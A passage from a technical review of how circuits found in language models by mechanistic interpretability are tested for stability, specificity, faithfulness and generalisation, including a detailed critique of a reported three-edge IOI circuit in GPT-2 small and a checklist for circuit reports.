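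Two models can use the same mechanism even if their circuits have few heads in common, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 3 in one model may have the same function as head 7 in another. Matching heads by function would avoid this problem, but it requires knowing what each head does.

Comparisons of circuit size were more stable. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph from models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. Within each kind, two versions of the extraction ranked the checkpoints in the same order by graph size. But for one kind, the order changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. A consistent size ranking doesn't mean that two extractions found the same components.

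### A procedure for repeated searches

Together, these studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Run the search at least three times with new prompts and random seeds, and shuffle the order of the heads if the method is ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more. Their own circuits took about ten GPU-hours each.
2. Report the overlap between the circuits together with the overlap expected by chance. Sheng and Fu add that researchers should state which graph they compared and how they broke ties.
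3. Test every circuit on the prompts from the other runs and conditions, keeping only its selected edges intact, since a source-level test would restore many others.
4. Keep the edges that appear in more than half of the circuits, and test the resulting circuit again.

An additional run that penalises overlap with the circuits already found can show how different an equally accurate circuit can be. Repeating the search without this penalty may never find such a circuit, because every run tends to pick the same easily found edges.

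Retesting in the last step matters because a majority vote can discard edges that the task needs. Suppose three edges carry the same signal, the circuit needs only one of them, and each search keeps one at random. After five searches, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the three appears in a majority of the circuits. In that case, the vote removes all three, and the combined circuit fails even though each of the original five worked. Putting any one of the three edges back repairs it, but the choice is arbitrary.

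## Testing whether a circuit is specific to its task and holds on other inputs

A circuit can be small, faithful and necessary for a task simply because the model needs it for every task. In an extreme case, removing GPT-2 small's first MLP block breaks IOI, but most likely also breaks nearly everything else the model can do. Li and Subramani therefore propose two further tests. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter on different examples of the task, and specific if removing it hurts performance on its task more than removing another task's circuit does.

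### Measuring consistency and specificity

They studied five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging science questions from ARC. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all the nodes and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's consensus circuit $S$ consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the consensus covers:

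$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They then set every node in $S$ to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they removed random sets from outside the circuit, matched to it in size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. They measured necessity as how much more accuracy the model lost without the circuit than without the random sets, as a share of its normal accuracy.

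For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses, in percentage points, when task $B$'s circuit is ablated. The specificity gap of task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of additions right, but only 30 per cent after its addition circuit is ablated, a drop of 60 points. If ablating each of the other five circuits instead lowers addition accuracy by 55, 62, 58, 61 and 59 points, the average drop is 59 points, only 1 point less than for the addition circuit. The addition circuit is clearly necessary, but ablating any of the others hurts addition about as much. If the other five drops were 20, 35, 25, 40 and 30 points, the gap would be 30 points.

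The averages over tasks and models (medians for reuse) were:

| Nodes | Scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but hardly specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. Li and Subramani still found this contrast when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

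Neuron reuse is low but still higher than chance. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the circuits, and reuse would be close to zero. Fixing the circuit size at a tenth of the neurons probably also makes neurons look less consistent than they are. That is far more than the 200 or so neurons that were enough for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, so many of the neurons that don't recur may never have mattered.

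A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that ablating each circuit does the same large damage or that ablating any of them does none. IOI's neuron circuits are an example of the second case, since ablating them left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

### The role of MLP blocks

The component circuits overlap mainly because EAP-IG scores MLP blocks highly on every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six consensus circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. Li and Subramani found that one of these heads sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Another attends to whatever the task is about: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean expressions and the names in IOI.

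The Gemma circuits are so large that this overlap is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of them and no heads, so any other set of 24 blocks would share at least 22 with it. The control can't match the circuit's size either, because only two blocks remain outside it. Some of the measured necessity may therefore come from removing many more blocks than the control did.

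With RelP, which selects fewer blocks in these models, the gap rises to about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap stays near zero under both methods, so the problem isn't confined to Gemma. But Li and Subramani ablated whole nodes. Two tasks could use the same blocks through different edges, and their experiments don't show whether circuits made of edges would be more specific.

To look for components specific to one task, they split each pair of circuits into shared and unshared components, this time using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared components caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. Comparing whole circuits can hide such task-specific components, because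 the other tasks' circuits include the shared components, and ablating those may be enough to ruin accuracy on addition.

### Whether shared parts are a problem

Earlier work had treated parts shared between circuits as encouraging. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task called Colored Objects, in which the prompt describes three objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads. Three inhibition heads and a negative name mover were important only for IOI, and three heads that collect information from the question were important only for Colored Objects.

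Li and Subramani object that such an overlap could come from parts that every task needs rather than from a shared algorithm. This objection is weaker for Merullo and colleagues' result than for Li and Subramani's own circuits. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so MLP blocks can't account for the overlap. They also point out that the published Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads with the IOI circuit.

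GPT-2 Medium got 49.6 per cent of the Colored Objects prompts right. Adjusting four attention heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for indirect object identification (IOI) raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent. Later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap between the two circuits alone.

Another way to compare tasks is to run one task's circuit on another task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, did this with a small model trained on ten ways of editing a string of symbols. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swap task, which exchanges the first and last symbols. But swapping leaves the middle symbols unchanged (A B C D becomes D B C A), so copying gets them right. On the symbols where the two tasks require different answers, faithfulness was 0.01. A cross-task test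 should therefore score only outputs that differ between the tasks.

Overlap between circuits did not reliably predict their function in this model. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string had some of the highest overlaps, with an IoU of 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse than most circuits on other tasks. Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could repeat just the last symbol, but the merged circuit did so 78 per cent of the time. This suggests that the parts can be recombined, although a merged circuit is also larger than either of its parts, and the extra size alone could help.

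One reply to the specificity results is that a model that generalises should be expected to reuse parts across tasks. Li and Subramani raise this possibility themselves. They suggest that general operations, such as looking up an earlier word, are useful in many tasks, and that a set of parts that performs them is worth studying in its own right. Merullo and colleagues add that if a model handled every task in its own way, a circuit for each task would be no more useful to researchers than the full model.

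This is a good reason to study shared parts, but it also changes how to interpret a small circuit. If a circuit has 3 per cent of the edges and most of it serves every task, its size is a poor measure of how much of the network is devoted to the task being studied. Reporting which parts are shared would make the percentage easier to understand.

### Failures that averages hide

A circuit can also fail within its own task. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model, measured by KL divergence on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. In the matched version, the two IOI prompts in a pair differed only in their names, while the mixed version paired any corrupted prompt with any clean one, so the place and the object could differ too.

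| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Mixed: mean | Mixed: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the model is almost certain of its answer, a KL divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 7,000. Such failures occur on ordinary-looking prompts. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun in a garden and Rachel gives a kiss to someone. The model continues with "Brandon", while the circuit confidently continues with "Rachel".

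Seven of the ten worst-matched prompts that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list involve a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight objects in the dataset. They suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Grouping all the pairs by object supported the link, but they didn't find the mechanism. The wording may also contribute, since all ten prompts say that the two people "had a lot of fun". Tests with so few objects may miss other failures, and the IOI prompts that Chen and colleagues used in 2026 still have the same eight.

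The Greater-Than circuit held up best. Even on the ten worst pairs in the mixed version, its top answer was the same as the model's. Divergences were high on those pairs because a war that began in 1694 leaves few possible final years, whereas the corrupted prompts, with years ending in 01, allow almost any.

The mixed version is a harsher test than the one these circuits originally passed, because signals about a different place and object enter through every edge left out of the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider it fair, since the published explanation of IOI doesn't involve places or objects. A poor score in the mixed version doesn't refute a circuit meant only to show how the model chooses between names. Failures in the matched version are stronger evidence against such a circuit.

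### Prompt families

Some of these failures could arise because the model handles different wordings differently. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. The 3,000 prompts covered 15 wordings, each with the right name first and then second. For every important attention decision, the method looks for the few signals from earlier components without which the head would attend elsewhere. The researchers recorded each circuit as a list of edges and the signals they carry, then grouped circuits with similar lists.

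In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither pattern was clear, and circuits for the same wording were hardly more alike than circuits in general. Franco and colleagues call such groups prompt families and summarise each by its representative circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in the family.

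In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 appears in the representative circuits for both name orders, but it receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. This can't work when the right name comes first, so the model relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two orders, using SAE features.

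The claim that IOI has no single circuit depends on which units are compared. The families were less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only nodes or only edges, without the signals. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that whole components recur across examples while finer units don't. In Gemma-2 2B, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 SAE features that at least half of the IOI examples shared, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Ablating each example's own top features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt.

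Prompt families also affect circuit size, because a circuit for the whole task must include the edges that each family needs. A search that averages each edge's effect over all prompts and keeps only the highest scores can drop an edge that is essential to one family. For example, an edge with an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest gets the same score as an edge with an effect of 0.5 on all of them.

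*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) formalizes this comparison. It divides a task into subtasks and calls a model's circuit stable if it changes by less than a chosen amount between them. Whether a circuit counts as stable therefore depends on how the task is divided. For example, splitting IOI by wording alone could miss the main difference in GPT-2 small.

### Choosing the test prompts

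Held-out prompts should use new sentences as well as new names. For example, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used 165 sentence frames for its IOI analysis, then tested on 27 other frames with 40 new names and on the 15 original IOI templates. Each name order should appear equally often and be scored separately.

Reworded prompts test the explanation as well as the circuit, provided the full model can still do the task. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the circuit's proposed method, discarding the repeated name, no longer gives an answer. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 2.12 instead of the usual 3.48. The hand-found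 IOI circuit had a larger difference than the model, at 2.72. With a third mention of Mary, the model's difference fell to 1.23 and the circuit's rose to 3.17.

The circuit's high accuracy on the reworded prompts comes from the ablation and is not evidence that it generalises well. Its duplicate token heads receive real signals only at the second "John", because that was the only repeated name in the original prompts. They therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time. The full model runs without this ablation, and its S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names. The score on reworded prompts should therefore measure whether the circuit agrees with the model, as well as whether its answer is correct.

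Searching for a circuit again on the reworded prompts can show what the old circuit lacks. Nainani and colleagues found that the new circuits contained every component of the original and added edges from the extra words. The edge overlap with the original was 92 per cent when the prompt mentioned Mary twice and 85 per cent when it mentioned her three times.

For the worst case, a modest random sample already gives a useful limit. If 5 per cent of all possible prompts have a KL divergence above some value, the chance that 59 independent prompts all stay below it is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 per cent. The highest KL divergence among 59 prompts is therefore an upper limit for 95 per cent of prompts, with 95 per cent confidence. The same argument requires 299 prompts to cover 99 per cent. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a general formula that allows tighter limits. If one sorts $n$ values, the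 chance that the value at position $\lceil (p + \epsilon)n \rceil$ is at least as high as the true $p$-th percentile is

$$F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p + \epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. With 1,282 prompts, a margin of one percentage point is enough for the 95th percentile. The samples must be independent, which a million pairs made from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts are not.

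These limits apply only to prompts like those in the sample, and they don't explain the failures. To explain them, someone has to read the prompts with the worst results, guess what they have in common and test the guess on new prompts. For the kisses and necklaces, this would mean combining every object with every wording and adding objects that aren't in the dataset.

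## A worked test of a three-edge circuit

The smallest circuit reported for IOI has three edges. In GPT-2 small, it runs from the input to the first MLP block (MLP 0), from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Its edge density is 0.009 per cent (3 of 32,491 edges). With every other edge set to zero, the circuit still scores the right name above the wrong one on 86.7 per cent of prompts.

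Chen and colleagues, who found the circuit, use it to argue that IOI has no indispensable components. Some of their results are hard to reconcile with one another, so the circuit is a good one for trying out the tests.

### How the search reached three edges

Chen and colleagues started from 20 DiscoGP circuits, found with a penalty on overlap, and kept only the edges that all of them shared. They also required every edge to lie on a path from the input to the output. After 16 circuits, 11 edges remained, and the last four circuits removed none. These 11 edges scored over 90 per cent by themselves. The researchers then searched them exhaustively for the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

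This search was easy because eleven edges have only 2,047 non-empty subsets, but it covered a tiny part of the network. It would also be feasible to test all 11,298 three-edge paths in GPT-2 small that could carry information about the prompt to the output. That would take about a third as many runs as one ACDC search, and would show whether this path is exceptional. The count excludes paths through query and key inputs, because a head's output doesn't depend on where it attends if its values are the same at every token.

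The circuit is also larger than its edge density suggests. MLP 0 and the value and output matrices of head 10.7 contain about 4.8 million weights, or 5.7 per cent of those in the model's layers, a share about 600 times the edge density. Chen and colleagues pruned only edges, so nobody knows how many of these weights the task needs.

### What the three edges may be computing

Chen and colleagues used only prompts that GPT-2 small gets right, so the circuit's accuracy of 86.7 per cent is also how often it agrees with the model. Guessing would give 50 per cent, which means the circuit keeps about 73 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing. The score compares only the two names, so the circuit's top prediction could be some other word.

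The wiring suggests how the circuit gets its answers. Head 10.7 receives no query or key signals from the prompt, so it should spread its attention evenly across the tokens. It can pass on only an average of what MLP 0 computes from each token separately.

Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the logits of names it attends to. In the sentence about Mary and John, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If each mention lowers a name's logit by 1, the logit for "John" falls by 2 and the logit for "Mary" by 1, so the circuit ranks "Mary" higher. The circuit would choose the wrong name when the head suppresses the right name more than twice as strongly per mention as the wrong one, which could account for many of the errors.

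In the full model, the same head makes the right answer less likely. If this explanation is correct, the three edges solve IOI with a counting trick that GPT-2 small doesn't normally use, so the circuit's success under zero ablation is weak evidence of how the model itself does the task.

Two experiments that need little compute could test the explanation. Shuffling the words of the prompt should barely change the circuit's answers, because the circuit has almost no information about word order. Mentioning Mary a second time should reduce the circuit's performance to roughly chance, whereas the full model still usually ranks "Mary" higher on such prompts. Chen and colleagues report neither experiment.

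### Cutting the edges out of the full model

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, singly, in pairs and all together:

| Edges cut from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 to head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| MLP 0 to head 10.7, and head 10.7 to output | 31.6% |
| Input to MLP 0, and head 10.7 to output | 31.4% |
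| Input to MLP 0, and MLP 0 to head 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A separate table in the paper gives 31.3 per cent for all three. A score of 31 per cent is far below chance, although the paper's text describes the complement as close to chance. The complements of the 20 larger circuits lack the same three edges and at least 680 others, yet they score between 44.7 and 47.9 per cent. Removing just three edges therefore leaves a network that usually ranks the wrong name higher, while removing hundreds more brings it closer to chance.

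A preference for the first or second name can't explain this, because the correct name comes first in half of the prompts. Something in the remaining network must still respond to which name occurs twice.

Cutting a second edge lowers accuracy by about 68 percentage points, which is even harder to explain. The three edges form a single path, so cutting any one of them breaks it. The model evidently still works after one cut, so a second should have little further effect.

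The path connects to the rest of the model, so cutting a second edge can still have some effect. MLP 0 also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer and writes to 407 other inputs. Head 10.7 writes to 38 inputs besides the output, all in the last two layers. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is cut, the edge from MLP 0 to that head can affect the answer only through those 38 connections. It is unclear why cutting that edge too would reverse the answer on two-thirds of the prompts. The head normally makes the right name less likely, so disabling it would be more likely to help the model answer correctly.

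The single cut between the input and MLP 0 also has a surprising result. Wang and colleagues found that MLP 0 was the only MLP block whose removal alone stopped the model from doing the task. After the cut, this block receives information about the prompt only through the heads in its layer, yet accuracy stays at 99.9 per cent.

The damage could be gradual even though accuracy drops suddenly. Suppose the right name leads by 3.5 logits and each cut reduces that lead by 2. One cut leaves a lead of 1.5, and two cuts leave −0.5, so accuracy collapses at the second cut. A third cut would leave −2.5 and should produce further errors on prompts where the original lead was larger, but the reported accuracy hardly changes at the third cut.

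The paper's appendices describe how the researchers built the intersections and chose the prompts, but don't explain why the complement does worse than guessing or why cutting any two edges has an effect that cutting only one doesn't. An error in the evaluation could also have produced these results. The code released by Chen and colleagues includes notebooks and saved circuits for their main comparisons, but not for this circuit, so someone checking for an error could enter the three edges by hand and record the logit difference after each cut.

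### Searching without the three edges

Removing the three edges from the larger IOI circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When Chen and colleagues barred DiscoGP from using these edges, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent. When they treated the two name orders as separate tasks and searched again without the three edges, they found working circuits for both, each with less than 3.5 per cent of the graph's edges. They conclude that the three edges seem indispensable only when IOI is treated as a single task.

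Splitting the task by name order also makes it easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting which name is repeated. Such a circuit would get nearly every prompt wrong when the names are in the other order. Chen and colleagues don't report how the circuits for one order perform on the other, so these circuits may not be doing IOI.

The counting explanation would fit this pattern. Counting works for both name orders, which could explain why a search over mixed prompts would keep the three edges. When all the prompts use the same order, position alone is enough to determine the answer.

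### Which tests are still missing

We need no further experiments to test minimality and completeness here. Without any one of its three edges, the circuit gives the same output for every prompt and does no better than chance, so all three are necessary. But the full model still scores at least 99.8 per cent when the same edge is removed, so the circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition.

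| Test | Result so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit alone, other edges at zero | 86.7% | Logit difference, KL divergence, accuracy over the whole vocabulary |
| Circuit alone, averages or corrupted values elsewhere | None | All scores |
| Circuit removed | 31% | Logit difference, separate scores for each name order |
| Minimality | Passes | – |
| Completeness | Fails | An account of what else the model uses |
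| Comparison with chance | None | Other three-edge paths, the same search on a randomised network |
| Repeated search | All three edges in all 20 circuits | Searches with other replacement values |
| Specificity | None | Effect of the cuts on other tasks |
| New prompts | None | New sentences, extra mentions of a name |

It is also unknown whether the circuit is relevant to other models. Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches with the overlap penalty on Pythia-160M. The IOI circuits they found there had 39 edges in common and an average accuracy of 79.6 per cent, but they don't report searching for a smaller core in that model.

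### What a circuit report should state

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that can run several of the missing tests. It has 13 search methods and six standard checks. Two checks measure faithfulness, one by replacing values outside the circuit with corrupted ones and the other by replacing them with zeros or averages. The other four repeat the search on new samples, vary the prompts, compare the circuit with other selections of the same size, and try it on a related task.

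The two faithfulness checks can disagree sharply. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, Seth and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 1.00 with corrupted values and 0.24 with zeros. A circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 0.85 with corrupted values and −2.61 with zeros, which means the isolated circuit leaned towards complying. CircuitKIT leaves negative scores as they are because raising them to zero would hide this reversal. These circuits kept about 70 per cent of the models' components, so the results don't show what a compact circuit would score.

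CircuitKIT's standard checks don't include the accuracy of the complement, minimality or completeness. The library also describes circuits as sets of components or neurons, so a claim about three edges needs a separate edge-level test. A full report would therefore state:

1. The model, the total number of edges in the graph, and whether the graph separates token positions and the query, key and value inputs of each head.
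2. The prompts, including their number, templates, balance, corrupted versions and any filtering. CircuitKIT can check in advance whether the prompt pairs line up token by token and whether the model can do the task.
3. The search method, its settings, the replacement values it used, the number of runs, and how the researchers chose the circuit they report.
4. The number of edges, the edge density, the components involved and the weights they hold, along with a curve of faithfulness against size.
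5. Edge-level faithfulness with zeros and at least one other replacement, measured by logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy, with the spread across prompts and the worst cases.
6. The complement's accuracy and logit difference, next to the values expected from guessing.
7. The effect of removing single edges and groups of edges, both from the circuit and from the full model.
8. The scores of connected circuits of the same size with similar components, and of circuits that the same search finds in a randomised network.
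9. The overlap between repeated searches, the overlap expected by chance, and each circuit's performance on the other runs' prompts.
10. The effect of removing the circuit on other tasks, and its agreement with the model on reworded prompts.
11. The proposed explanation of what each part does, with at least one prediction tested on new prompts.
12. The measured effect of any change to the model that the circuit is supposed to guide. In one of Seth and colleagues' pruning experiments, methods with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78).
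13. The tests that the researchers did not run, and any results they cannot explain.
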